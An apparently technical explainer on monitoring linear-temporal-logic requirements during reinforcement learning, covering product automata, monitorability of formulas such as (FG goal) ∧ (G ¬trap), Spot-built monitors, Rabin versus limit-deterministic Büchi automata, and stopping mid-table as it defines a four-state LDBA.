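# Monitoring temporal-logic violations with limit-deterministic Büchi automata during reinforcement learning

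## Traces, temporal logic and automata

Monitoring temporal-logic violations during reinforcement learning means checking, at every step of training, whether the agent's behaviour has broken a requirement written in a formal logic. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Requirements about the order of events, or about what must hold forever, are hard to express as such rewards. Linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about infinite sequences, expresses them in short formulas. A program can translate each formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads a sequence. This automaton runs alongside the agent as the monitor.

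The method comes from probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability that a known random system satisfies a formula. *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes* (Sadigh, Kim and colleagues, 2014) applied it to reinforcement learning, where the learner does not know the system's transition probabilities, using deterministic Rabin automata. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) replaced these with limit-deterministic Büchi automata (LDBAs), whose accepting transitions all lie in a deterministic part that a run cannot leave once it enters.

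### From trajectory to trace

The usual model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states, a set A of actions and a transition function T, where T(s, a)(s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. At each step t, the agent observes the state sₜ and chooses an action aₜ, the environment moves to state sₜ₊₁, and the agent receives a reward rₜ.

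A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. In general, it maps the whole history so far to a probability distribution over actions, but a memoryless policy depends only on the current state. Training usually aims to maximize the expected discounted return, the average value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight.

The loop produces a trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, and so on. Its states may be coordinates or joint angles, which make a rule such as "never enter the trap" hard to state. The designer therefore chooses a finite set of atomic propositions, which are basic statements about the environment that are true or false at each step. The designer also chooses a labelling function L that maps each state to its label, the set of propositions true in that state. Applying L along the trajectory gives the trace L(s₀),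 L(s₁), L(s₂), …, and the monitor receives only this trace.

Monitoring depends on the labels that L assigns, so if the designer forgets to label a hazardous cell, no monitor will report a violation when the agent enters it. Because L takes only states as input, a requirement about actions, such as "never brake twice in a row", needs an environment whose state records the last action.

### Linear temporal logic

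Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Every atomic proposition is a formula. If α and β are formulas, then so are ¬α (not α), α ∨ β (α or β), X α (next α) and α U β (α until β). The remaining symbols are abbreviations. "And" (∧) and "implies" (→) have their usual definitions, F α (eventually α) stands for true U α, and G α (always α) stands for ¬F¬α.

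To define when a trace satisfies a formula, write w = w₀, w₁, w₂, … for the trace and wʲ for what remains of it after deleting the first j labels. The trace w satisfies an atomic proposition a if a belongs to w₀, its first label. "Not" and "or" work as in ordinary logic. The temporal operators look further along the trace:

| Formula | w satisfies it if | A requirement in words | The requirement in LTL |
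|---|---|---|---|
| X α | w¹ satisfies α | One step from now, be off the dock | X ¬dock |
| F α | wⁱ satisfies α for some i ≥ 0 | Reach the charger at some point | F charger |
| G α | wⁱ satisfies α for every i ≥ 0 | Never enter the trap | G ¬trap |
| α U β | wⁱ satisfies β for some i ≥ 0, and wʲ satisfies α for every j < i | Stay off the road until the light is green | ¬road U green |

F and G include the present step, so an agent that starts at the charger has already satisfied F charger. "Until" requires its second condition to hold eventually, as well as its first to hold up to that point. If the light never turns green, the trace therefore violates ¬road U green, even if the agent stays off the road forever.

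Most useful requirements nest the operators, and the order of nesting matters. GF goal means that at every step the agent is at the goal or will reach it later, so it visits the goal infinitely often. FG goal means that from some step onward the agent is always at the goal. An agent that steps in and out of the goal forever satisfies the first formula and violates the second. Sadigh and colleagues describe GF requirements as surveillance and FG requirements as stability. Hahn and colleagues include a longer formula, G(p → XG ¬q) ∧ G(q → XG ¬p), in their test problems. The agent may visit p-states or q-states, but once it visits one kind, it must not visit the other from the next step on.

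An infinite trace either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it. Because the environment is stochastic, a fixed policy can produce many trajectories, and the probability that the policy satisfies a formula is the total probability of the trajectories whose traces satisfy it. A monitor's verdict applies only to the trace it observes, so it is a much narrower claim than one about the policy. Because training episodes are finite, some researchers change the logic. *Do It for HER* (2026), for example, uses LTLf, a variant of LTL that evaluates formulas on finite traces.

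### A requirement with two halves

The formula φ = (FG goal) ∧ (G ¬trap) means that the agent must eventually reach the goal and stay there, and must always avoid the trap. Hahn and colleagues introduce it as a typical requirement for an agent in an MDP. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) uses the same formula, with a for the goal and c for the trap, to explain LTL and LDBAs.

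Two propositions allow four labels: ∅ (neither is true), {goal}, {trap} and {goal, trap}. The last occurs only if some state is both a goal and a trap. Many environments have no such state, but a complete automaton for φ still needs a transition for this label. It should be the same as the transition for {trap}, because a trap violates G ¬trap whether or not goal is also true.

In each of the traces below, the last label shown repeats forever.

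| Trace | FG goal | G ¬trap | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅, {goal}, ∅, {goal}, {goal}, {goal}, … | true | true | satisfied |
| ∅, {trap}, ∅, {goal}, {goal}, {goal}, … | true | false | violated |
| ∅, {goal}, {goal}, ∅, ∅, ∅, … | false | true | violated |

The satisfying trace leaves the goal early on, which is allowed because FG goal only requires the trace to stay at the goal from some point on. The trace that enters the trap violates the formula at its second label, and staying at the goal forever afterwards would not change this. ∅, {trap} is therefore a bad prefix, a finite trace that no continuation can make satisfy the formula.

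No finite part of the trace that leaves the goal for good proves a violation, because the agent could still return to the goal and stay there, however many ∅ labels have gone by. Both this trace and the one that enters the trap violate φ, but a monitor can establish only the second violation during training.

### Büchi automata

A Büchi automaton is a finite-state machine that accepts or rejects infinite sequences. It has a finite set Q of states, an initial state q₀, a transition function δ that gives the possible next states for each current state and label, and a set of accepting transitions. A run on a trace starts in q₀ and follows one permitted transition per label. The automaton accepts the trace if some run on it takes accepting transitions infinitely often.

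Definitions of Büchi automata differ slightly in where they place acceptance marks. Hahn and colleagues put them on transitions, as do Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. Shao puts them on states, as do Hau and Abate (2026) in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. The two conventions can express the same requirements, but code written for one will misread an automaton written for the other.

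A requirement that accepting transitions occur infinitely often sets no minimum frequency. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that guarantees an accepting transition every ten steps with one that has a 0.5 probability of never taking one and otherwise takes one at every step. The first policy is better because it satisfies the requirement with certainty, but a count of accepting transitions would rank the second higher.

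An automaton is deterministic if each state and label allow at most one next state, and complete if they allow at least one. The formula ψ = (GF goal) ∧ (G ¬trap), a close relative of φ, requires the agent to keep returning to the goal and never enter the trap. Two automaton states are enough for ψ, "safe" and "broken". From "safe", the labels ∅ and {goal} both lead back to "safe", and the {goal} transition is the only accepting one. Any label containing trap leads from "safe" to "broken", and every label leads from "broken" back to "broken". This automaton is deterministic and complete, so each trace has exactly one run on it, and a monitor can look up a single current state after every step.

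Changing GF to FG turns ψ back into φ, and a deterministic Büchi automaton is no longer enough, because none accepts exactly the traces that satisfy FG goal. Roughly, such an automaton would have to determine from a finite part of the trace that the agent will never leave the goal again.

A nondeterministic automaton, which can have several next states for the same state and label, avoids the problem by guessing. For FG goal it needs two states, "waiting" and "committed". In "waiting", the run can stay there whatever the label, and can also move to "committed" if the label contains goal. In "committed", the run stays there along an accepting transition if the label contains goal. There is no transition for any other label, so the run ends.

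On the trace ∅, {goal}, ∅, {goal}, {goal}, …, a run that commits at the first visit to the goal ends one step later. A run that commits at the second visit takes accepting transitions forever, and a run that stays in "waiting" never takes one. One accepting run is enough, so the automaton accepts the trace. On a trace that leaves the goal forever, every run either ends or stays in "waiting", so the automaton rejects the trace.

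This definition is sound, but it does not specify how a program should choose when to commit, and the right moment depends on labels that have not arrived yet.

### The product of environment and automaton

A corridor has three cells, with a trap at the left end, the start in the middle and the goal at the right end. One agent has entered the trap and returned to the start, while another has not yet moved. Both are in the same environment state and face the same probabilities from here on, but only the first has violated G ¬trap. An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so it cannot treat the two agents differently.

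The remedy is to add the automaton's state to the environment's. With the two-state automaton for ψ, the agent that visited the trap is at (start, broken) and the other at (start, safe). For an MDP and a deterministic automaton, the product is a new decision process whose states are all such pairs (s, q). It starts in (s₀, q₀) and has the same actions as the MDP. Hahn and colleagues define its transition probabilities as follows:

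T×((s, q), a)((s′, q′)) = T(s, a)(s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise.

All the randomness in a product transition comes from the environment, since the label determines the automaton's move. A product transition is accepting when its automaton transition is accepting. The corridor has three cells and the automaton has two states, so the product has six states. A learner does not have to list them beforehand. Hau and Abate, for example, compute product states only as needed.

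In this definition, the automaton reads L(s), the label of the state that the agent is leaving, as it does in the products of Sadigh and colleagues and Kazemi and colleagues. Hau and Abate use L(s′), the label of the state that the agent is entering. The choice affects when an implementation registers a violation. Suppose the agent steps from the start into the trap and back. Under the first convention, the product passes through (start, safe), (trap, safe) and (start, broken), so the violation registers one step late. Under Hau and Abate's convention, the product goes directly from (start, safe) to (trap, broken).

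A one-step delay is harmless on an infinite trace but may not be in training. If the simulator ends the episode as soon as the agent touches the trap, a monitor that reads the label of the state the agent just left never processes the trap's label, so it reports no violation unless the programmer feeds it that last label by hand. Reading the label of the state entered avoids this problem, but the definition, taken literally, skips the label of s₀, so the monitor misses the violation when an agent begins in a forbidden state.

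The product turns a rule about history into a rule about the current pair of states. For example, "the agent has entered the trap at some time in the past" becomes "the current automaton state is 'broken'". Rewards and costs can depend on the automaton state, and standard learning algorithms run on the product without modification. *Do It for HER* gives the same justification for LTLf: transitions and rewards in the product are Markovian because the automaton state records the relevant history.

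The policy gains memory in the same way. If the corridor has a key at its left end and a door at its right, the formula F(key ∧ F door) requires the agent to reach the key and then the door. A deterministic memoryless policy always turns the same way in the middle cell, so it never reaches both. On the product, a memoryless policy can turn left while the automaton is in its "no key yet" state and right once that state has changed. Sadigh and colleagues and Kazemi and colleagues state that, in general, a memoryless policy on the product corresponds to a finite-memory policy in the original environment, with the automaton's state as the memory.

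Kazemi and colleagues note that, for a deterministic automaton, the highest probability of an accepting run that any policy can achieve on the product equals the highest probability of satisfying the requirement in the original MDP. With a nondeterministic automaton, the agent must also choose the automaton's moves, and the equality can fail because choosing well may require knowledge of the future. In a random environment, the agent cannot always tell whether its current stay at the goal will last. If it commits too early, the run on the product is not accepting, even though the trace may go on to satisfy the formula.

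The two-state construction that worked for ψ does not work for φ, because φ contains FG goal. Sadigh and colleagues kept the automaton deterministic and adopted the more complicated Rabin acceptance condition, which specifies transitions that must recur and transitions that must eventually stop. The alternative is to keep Büchi acceptance and allow a limited amount of guessing.

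## Which violations a finite run can show

Any automaton's verdicts can depend only on the labels received so far. Before building one, the designer should therefore separate the violations that a finite trace can prove from those that no finite trace can prove. This division depends only on the formula, so the designer can make it before training starts.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

The counterpart of a bad prefix is a good prefix, a finite trace that satisfies the formula however it continues. Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi introduced both terms in 2001. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, uses them to define LTL3, a three-valued version of LTL that evaluates the same formulas on finite traces. The verdict is "true" after a good prefix, "false" after a bad prefix and "inconclusive" after any other.

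The formula ¬spawn U init requires a C++ program to finish its initialisation before it spawns a thread. If the program spawns a thread first, the verdict is false. If initialisation finishes first, the verdict is true, whatever the program does later. Until one of these events occurs, the verdict is inconclusive. A monitor with only two truth values would have to count this waiting period as a success or a failure.

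Extending a good prefix always gives another good prefix, and likewise for bad prefixes, so a verdict of "true" or "false" is final. An inconclusive verdict can still become definite while the C++ program is initialising, but it is permanent for GF goal, because after any finite trace the agent could keep returning to the goal forever or never return to it. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace an ugly prefix if no finite extension of it is good or bad, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly prefix.

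A requirement is a safety requirement if every violating trace has a bad prefix, and a co-safety requirement if every satisfying trace has a good prefix. A liveness requirement has no bad prefix, so every finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies it. The classes overlap, and many formulas belong to none of them.

| Formula | Violations that a finite trace can prove | Satisfaction that a finite trace can prove | Class |
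|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬trap | all | none | safety |
| F charger | none | all | co-safety and liveness |
| ¬road U green | entering the road before green, but not waiting forever | all | co-safety |
| FG goal | none | none | liveness |
| φ = (FG goal) ∧ (G ¬trap) | entering the trap, but not failing to settle at the goal | none | none of the three |

### What a monitor can report about φ

The verdict for φ is inconclusive until the agent enters the trap, and false from then on. Leaving the goal does not change the verdict. It is never true, because no finite trace rules out a later visit to the trap.

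FG goal alone is not monitorable, and every finite trace is an ugly prefix for it. φ is monitorable because any trace that has avoided the trap becomes a bad prefix if the next label contains trap. But adding G ¬trap doesn't make it any easier to detect a failure to settle at the goal. An agent that wanders between ordinary cells forever violates φ, and the monitor never raises an alarm. Even when a specification is monitorable, we still need to check which violations the monitor can detect.

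The word "monitorable" is often used for several different notions. In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) arrange these notions in a hierarchy and check all their proofs with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The table below applies four of their conditions to formulas that some traces satisfy and others violate. Its last column adds FG goal ∧ X ¬trap, which forbids the trap only at the second label.

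| Condition | G ¬trap | φ | FG goal | FG goal ∧ X ¬trap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad monitorable: at least one bad prefix exists | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Monitorable in Bauer and colleagues' sense: every finite trace has a good or bad extension | yes | yes | no | no |
| Safety: every violating trace has a bad prefix | yes | no | no | no |
| Strong monitorable: every infinite trace has a good or bad prefix | no | no | no | no |

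The safety row matters most for counting violations because it is the only row where an infinite trace that never triggers an alarm must satisfy the requirement. The last column shows that a monitor can become useless partway through an episode. If the second label does not contain trap, only FG goal remains, and the monitor can never reach a verdict. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking whether a verdict is reachable from each monitor state, so that a program can discard a monitor once it enters a state where none is.

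All these definitions cover every possible sequence of labels, including those the environment cannot produce. Suppose a one-way door leads out of the goal region into a room with no exit and no trap. Once the agent goes through, it can no longer satisfy φ in this environment. The trace is still not a bad prefix, because some continuation of the labels would satisfy φ, and the monitor has no information that the door is one-way. An alarm is therefore conclusive if the labels are correct, but the monitor may raise no alarm even when failure is already certain.

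Monitoring each part of a formula separately and combining the verdicts can delay an alarm or miss it altogether. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024), in *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations*, compare F a ∨ F ¬a with F b ∨ F ¬c. Before any label arrives, both halves of each formula are inconclusive. The first formula as a whole is already true, because every label either contains a or does not, but the second is inconclusive. No rule for combining two inconclusive verdicts can be right in both cases. The same problem affects violations. The formula G ¬a ∧ F a is false from the start, but separate monitors for G ¬a and F a would raise no alarm on a trace that never contains a.

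They assign to each formula the set of traces that settle it, and combine these sets instead of the verdicts. They also prove that formula progression is correct. This technique rewrites the formula after each label into what remains to be satisfied. For example, after a label with a button press and a red light but no green light, G(press → red U green) becomes (red U green) ∧ G(press → red U green). The proof assumes that the program detects every rewritten formula that has become always true or always false. A simplifier that uses little compute may miss some of these formulas, and then the alarm comes late or never.

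### How Spot turns a formula into a monitor

*Translating an LTL formula into a monitor*, a documentation page for the automata library Spot, uses the example G(press → red U green), which means that whenever someone presses the button, the red light must be on until the green light comes on. The generated monitor has two states, here called "idle" and "pending", and starts in "idle". It detects a violation when the current state has no transition for the latest label, so it has no alarm state.

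| Current state | Green on | Green off, red on | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | idle | pending if someone presses, otherwise idle | violation if someone presses, otherwise idle |
| pending | idle | pending | violation |

If someone presses the button and the red light then stays on forever, the monitor stays in "pending" and never reports a violation. But the original formula is false on this trace, because "until" requires the green light to come on eventually. The monitor instead checks G(press → red W green), where W is "weak until" and α W β holds if α U β holds or α holds forever.

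This follows from how the library builds monitors. For a formula that is not a safety requirement, Spot builds a monitor for the smallest safety requirement that contains it, meaning the one that accepts every trace the formula accepts and the fewest others. The construction has five steps, and φ is small enough to work through by hand. We start with the previous section's automaton for FG goal, which has the states "waiting" and "committed", and remove every transition whose label contains trap.

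1. Translate the formula into a Büchi automaton. Spot uses a generalized kind, which may have several sets of accepting transitions and requires a run to use each set infinitely often. For φ, one set is enough, and it contains only the loop at "committed".
2. Remove the parts of the automaton that cannot reach an accepting cycle, since no accepting run passes through them. In the automaton for φ, both states can reach the accepting loop, so both stay.
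3. Delete the acceptance condition. From now on, a trace is acceptable as long as some run on it can continue.
4. Make the automaton deterministic by tracking the set of states that its runs could have reached. For φ, this set is {waiting} after ∅ and {waiting, committed} after {goal}. A label with trap leaves the set empty, which means a violation.
5. Minimise the result by merging states that permit the same continuations. Both sets permit exactly the traces without trap, so they merge into a single state with a loop for every label without trap.

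The resulting monitor checks only G ¬trap, with no part of FG goal left in it. Applying the same steps to FG goal alone gives a single state that loops on every label, so that monitor can never report a violation.

Step 4 works even though no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy FG goal, because Step 3 discards the condition about what happens infinitely often. This leaves a question about finite traces, for which the set construction always works. Discarding that condition also means that the monitor cannot replace the Büchi automaton as a source of learning signals for FG goal.

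Two commands cover most practical uses. `ltlfilt --count --safety -f 'G(press -> red U green)'` prints 1 if the formula is a safety requirement and 0 if it is not, as here. `ltl2tgba -D -M 'G(press -> red U green)'` builds the deterministic monitor. Without `-D`, the library may return a nondeterministic monitor if that is smaller, and the training code would then have to track several states at once. The code must also treat a missing transition as a violation. If it catches the failed lookup and leaves the monitor in its current state, it never reports a violation.

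Spot's documentation uses "monitorable" to mean "safety", a narrower sense than that of Bauer and colleagues. G(press → red U green) is monitorable in their sense, because pressing the button with both lights off always produces a bad prefix, but it is not monitorable in Spot's sense.

A second difference is that Spot's monitors cannot distinguish a good prefix, after which the requirement is certain to hold, from an ugly prefix, after which no further observation can settle whether it holds. Spot builds on a construction by Marcelo d'Amorim and Grigore Roşu that merges all states from which no violation is reachable. To separate the two kinds of prefix, Bauer and colleagues build one automaton for the formula and another for its negation. They keep only the states from which an accepting run exists and follow both automata along the trace. The verdict is false when the automaton for the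 formula has no such state left, true when the automaton for the negation has none left, and inconclusive while both still have one.

### How many formulas never give a verdict

Papers on monitoring often cite a figure of 44% for the share of formulas that are not monitorable. It comes from Bauer and colleagues, who generated monitors for formulas from a survey of software specifications by Matthew Dwyer and others. Of the 447 specifications in the survey, 108 were labeled LTL, and 97 of these were usable formulas. For 43 of the 97, or 44.3%, the smallest monitor had a single state that always returned "inconclusive". A later passage in the same paper gives the count as 44 instead of 43.

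Chen and colleagues repeated the count with a tool that tests monitorability automatically and found 42. Their result differs from the earlier one on one formula. They inspected its monitor and found that the formula has bad prefixes. *From LTL to rLTL Monitoring* (Mascle, Neider and colleagues, 2018), which cites the 44% figure, also reports a formula for which two tools built different monitors, one with one state and the other with eight. The paper leaves that formula out of its results. The monitor that Chen and colleagues draw for their disputed formula also has eight states, so it is probably the same formula. The corrected share is 42 out of 97, or 43.3%.

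Among the 55 monitorable formulas, Chen and colleagues found 40 for which a finite run can show only violation, 6 for which it can show only satisfaction, and 9 for which it can show either. A violation monitor can therefore raise an alarm for 49 of the 97 formulas, about half.

Both shares count formulas, not the violations a monitor misses. φ would count as monitorable even though an agent can violate it forever without an alarm. The survey also covers concurrent and reactive software, where requests that need an eventual response are common. G(request → F response) is the standard example of a formula that never yields a verdict. A set of robot requirements with more forbidden regions and fewer open-ended responses could give a quite different share.

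### What robust semantics changes

Mascle and colleagues report that all 97 formulas become monitorable under robust linear temporal logic (rLTL), which Paulo Tabuada and Daniel Neider developed to distinguish small violations from large ones. In LTL, a trace on which p fails once and a trace on which p never holds both violate G p, with no distinction between them. In rLTL, the value of G p is four bits that record whether the trace satisfies G p, FG p, GF p and F p. A trace on which p always holds has the value 1111, one on which p fails at least once but only finitely many times has 0111, and one on which p never holds has 0000.

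The rLTL monitor returns 0, 1 or "?" for each bit, by the same rule as LTL3. In one example, a drone must always fly stably. If take-off is shaky, an LTL monitor returns "false" and keeps returning it for the rest of the flight. The rLTL monitor returns 0???, meaning that perfect stability has been violated but the weaker versions are still undecided. Once the drone flies stably for the first time, the output becomes 0??1. For 76 of the 97 formulas, the rLTL monitor had more distinct outputs than the LTL monitor.

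The jump from about 56% to 100% depends on a weaker definition of success. A formula counts as monitorable in rLTL if every finite trace has an extension that settles at least one of the four bits. For FG goal, the first two bits both stand for FG goal, the third for GF goal and the fourth for F goal. The monitor outputs ???? until the agent first reaches the goal and ???1 from then on. It can therefore confirm that the agent has reached the goal at least once, which may be useful during training, but it cannot detect that the agent has failed to stay there.

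For φ, robust monitoring adds some information after a violation. The output is 0??? if the agent enters the trap before it has reached the goal, and becomes 0??1 if it reaches the goal later. The two middle bits remain open because they concern what happens forever or infinitely often. Mascle and colleagues show that ¬GF s gives ???? after every finite trace, so the result for the 97 formulas does not extend to every formula.

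Another way to avoid inconclusive verdicts is to guess. RV-LTL, a later logic by Bauer and colleagues, replaces "inconclusive" with "presumably true" or "presumably false" by evaluating the formula as if the trace had ended at the current step. Amjad and colleagues object that such answers can be arbitrary. Their example is a light that alternates between on and off, with the requirement GF on. The verdict is "presumably true" if observation stops while the light is on and "presumably false" if it stops one step later, although the light's behaviour is the same. Marking a training episode as successful because the agent was at the goal in the final step is the same kind of guess about FG goal.

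### Splitting a requirement

Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every requirement on infinite traces is the conjunction of a safety requirement and a liveness requirement. Amjad and colleagues give a new proof based on finite prefixes. The safety part is the safety closure, which contains every infinite trace with no bad prefix. This is the same smallest safety requirement that Spot monitors. For φ, the safety closure is G ¬trap.

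The general construction uses "the original requirement holds, or the trace is outside the safety closure" as the liveness part. For φ, this gives φ ∨ F trap, which an agent can satisfy by entering the trap. The theorem still holds because the safety part excludes those traces, but rewarding this liveness part on its own would be a serious mistake. FG goal is also a liveness requirement and gives φ when combined with G ¬trap, but entering the trap does not satisfy it. Looking for a liveness requirement like this is usually better than using the general formula.

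A rule for overtaking shows how to make the split in practice. A car must never touch a solid line, and whenever it pulls out to pass, it must keep a safe gap until it is back in its lane. With the propositions solid, pass, gap and lane, the rule is

G ¬solid ∧ G(pass → gap U lane).

1. Replace each α U β that the formula requires to hold with (α W β) ∧ F β, which has the same meaning. The rule becomes G ¬solid ∧ G(pass → gap W lane) ∧ G(pass → F lane).
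2. Test each conjunct with `ltlfilt --safety`. G ¬solid and G(pass → gap W lane) are safety requirements. G(pass → F lane) is not.
3. Check that the remaining conjunct does not conflict with the others. Here, any finite trace without a safety violation can continue with the label {lane} forever, which satisfies the whole rule. The two safety conjuncts are therefore the complete safety closure. In G ¬a ∧ F a, this check would fail, and the closure would be stricter than G ¬a.
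4. Build the monitor from the whole formula, so that it also detects conflicts between conjuncts.
5. Run the monitor on short traces written by hand, including at least one that violates the rule without triggering an alarm.

For the overtaking rule, four traces are enough to show what the monitor covers. In each of them, the last label shown repeats forever.

| Trace | The rule | The monitor |
|---|---|---|
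| {pass, gap}, {gap}, {lane}, … | satisfied | no alarm |
| {pass, gap}, {gap, solid}, {lane}, … | violated | alarm at the second label |
| {pass, gap}, ∅, {lane}, … | violated | alarm at the second label |
| {pass, gap}, {gap}, {gap}, … | violated | no alarm |

The car in the last trace keeps its gap but never returns to its lane. If that failure matters during training, the designer can set a deadline, such as returning within 20 steps of pulling out. This is a safety requirement, because a finite trace can show that the car has missed it. It is also stricter than the original rule, since it forbids overtaking that ends safely after 21 steps. Without a deadline, the monitor cannot detect a violation of G(pass → F lane), so zero alarms provide no evidence that the car satisfies it.

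## Why the automaton is limit-deterministic

A monitor that only raises alarms has no acceptance condition, so it can always be deterministic. The liveness part of a requirement, such as FG goal, needs an acceptance condition because whether a trace satisfies it depends only on what happens infinitely often. The choice of condition determines how much nondeterminism the automaton needs and how easily acceptance can be turned into a reward.

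### Why determinism and Büchi acceptance are not enough

No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the traces that satisfy FG goal. Suppose one did. On a trace that repeats {goal} forever, it would take an accepting transition after finitely many labels. If a single ∅ came next, followed by {goal} forever, the trace would still satisfy FG goal, so the automaton would take another accepting transition after the ∅. Inserting another ∅ after each such transition produces a trace with infinitely many ∅ labels and infinitely many accepting transitions. The automaton would accept this trace, which violates FG goal because the agent is outside the goal infinitely often.

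The proof uses determinism when it joins the pieces, because a deterministic automaton has one run on each finite trace and every extension continues that run. If the automaton is nondeterministic, it can accept each extension with a different run, so the proof no longer reaches a contradiction.

### Guesses that depend on the future

Unrestricted nondeterminism causes a different problem. *Good-for-MDPs Automata for Probabilistic Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an automaton that reads infinite sequences of the letters a and b. Before each letter, the run must guess which one comes next, and a wrong guess ends the run. The automaton accepts every sequence, because for each one there is a run that guesses correctly every time.

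Now let a process produce a or b with probability ½ at each step. Its trace is certain to be in the automaton's language. But on the product, the agent must make each guess before the letter arrives, so its first n guesses are all correct with probability 1/2ⁿ, which tends to 0 as n grows. The product therefore gives a satisfaction probability of 0 when the true value is 1.

This kind of error can make the product underestimate the best achievable probability of satisfying the requirement, but never overestimate it, because any trace with an accepting run on the product satisfies the requirement.

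### Rabin acceptance and the choice of a pair

A deterministic Rabin automaton (DRA) can express every LTL formula without guessing. Its acceptance condition is a list of pairs, each containing a set of bad transitions and a set of good ones. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair, the bad transitions eventually stop occurring and at least one good transition recurs forever.

For φ, the two states "safe" and "broken" from the automaton for ψ are enough, with a single pair of good and bad transitions. The good transition is the {goal} loop at "safe". The bad transitions are the ∅ loop at "safe" and every loop at "broken". A run that meets this condition never enters the trap state "broken" and takes the ∅ loop only finitely often, which is exactly what φ requires.

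The difficulty arises when a learner needs a reward. Sadigh and colleagues defined one reward function for each pair, with a penalty −R₋ for a bad transition, a reward R₊ for a good one and 0 for any other. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then maximizing the discounted reward for some pair gives such a policy, provided the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the penalty is large enough relative to the reward.

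Hahn and colleagues refuted this claim in 2018 with a four-cell grid and the formula ((FG g₀) ∨ (FG g₁)) ∧ G ¬b. The agent must settle in a g₀ cell or a g₁ cell and never enter a b cell. The action "rest" leaves it where it is, and "go" moves it to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p.

| Cell | Label | "go" with probability p | "go" with probability 1 − p |
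|---|---|---|---|
| start | none | row neighbour | column neighbour |
| row neighbour of the start | g₀ | start | opposite corner |
| column neighbour of the start | g₁ | opposite corner | start |
| opposite corner | b | column neighbour | row neighbour |

The best policy is to choose "go" once and then "rest" forever. The agent lands on g₀ or g₁, and either satisfies the formula, so the policy succeeds with probability 1.

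The DRA for this formula has one pair for g₀ and one for g₁. With the reward for the g₀ pair, a learner maximizes the probability x of settling in the g₀ cell. The first "go" reaches that cell with probability p. Otherwise the agent lands in the g₁ cell, where resting never earns the positive reward, so it chooses "go" again. The second "go" returns it to the start with probability 1 − p and takes it to the b cell with probability p, so x = p + (1 − p)²x, which gives x = 1/(2 − p). The same calculation for the g₁ pair gives 1/(1 + p). At p = ½, both values are ⅔.

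Whichever pair the designer picks, the learner leaves a cell where it could have satisfied the formula forever and risks a permanent violation. It also reports a best satisfaction probability of ⅔ instead of 1. A larger penalty does not help, because the right pair depends on where the first "go" takes the agent, and the designer has to choose before training.

A second counterexample by Hahn and colleagues concerns how often the agent receives rewards. Its formula, (G ¬b) ∧ (GF g), needs only a deterministic Büchi automaton, which is a DRA with one pair and no bad transitions. The agent receives the same reward for every accepting transition. One action in the first cell guarantees satisfaction, but a riskier action gives a higher average reward whenever a probability in the environment exceeds ½. Büchi acceptance therefore removes the choice of a Rabin pair, but the reward still needs a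 more careful design than a fixed amount per accepting transition.

### How strong the case against Rabin automata is

Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026) give the usual argument for LDBAs in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*. A reward based on Büchi acceptance can be made to agree with the satisfaction probability. They describe this as impossible for Rabin acceptance, but that claim is too strong in general, for two reasons.

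With a single pair, the learner doesn't have to choose between pairs. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020) handles this case by varying the discount factor by state. States that must recur give a small reward and discount later rewards more than ordinary states do, so that the frequency of visits matters little. States that must eventually stop recurring give no reward and discount later rewards even more heavily. Because φ has a one-pair DRA, this method is an alternative to using an LDBA for φ.

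*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that DRAs with several pairs can be translated to average reward, but only if the reward function has memory. Its example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. Under a reward function without memory, a car that visits once and then stays on the road forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits, because both end up repeating the same step.

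Remembering only the DRA's state is still not enough. An end component is a set of product states and actions within which the agent can remain forever and reach any state from any other. An accepting end component can contain a smaller one that is not accepting, so a fixed reward for every step inside the larger one would reward the agent equally for staying in the smaller one. The translation therefore uses a reward machine, a finite-state machine that issues rewards, and gives the full reward only if the agent commits to a minimal accepting end component with one action per state. This machine reads the environment's states as well as the labels. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* cites an earlier result that no such translation exists for LTL if the machine reads only labels, and the monitors described here receive only labels. Rabin acceptance is therefore usable,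 but the reward requires a substantial construction of its own.

### The definition, and the automaton for φ

An LDBA is a Büchi automaton whose states form two disjoint sets, the initial component Q_I and the accepting component Q_A, with these properties:

1. The initial state q₀ is in Q_I.
2. Every accepting transition starts and ends in Q_A.
3. Each state in Q_A has at most one next state for each label.
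4. Every transition from a state in Q_A leads to a state in Q_A.

This definition allows any amount of nondeterminism within Q_I. Abate and colleagues use a narrower form in which both components are deterministic and the only choices are jumps, or ε-transitions, which move from Q_I to Q_A without reading a label. A run can jump at most once, and every accepting run jumps exactly once because all accepting transitions are within Q_A.

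In this form, a complete LDBA for φ has four states. It starts in "waiting".

| State | Component | On ∅ | On {goal} | On any label with trap | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
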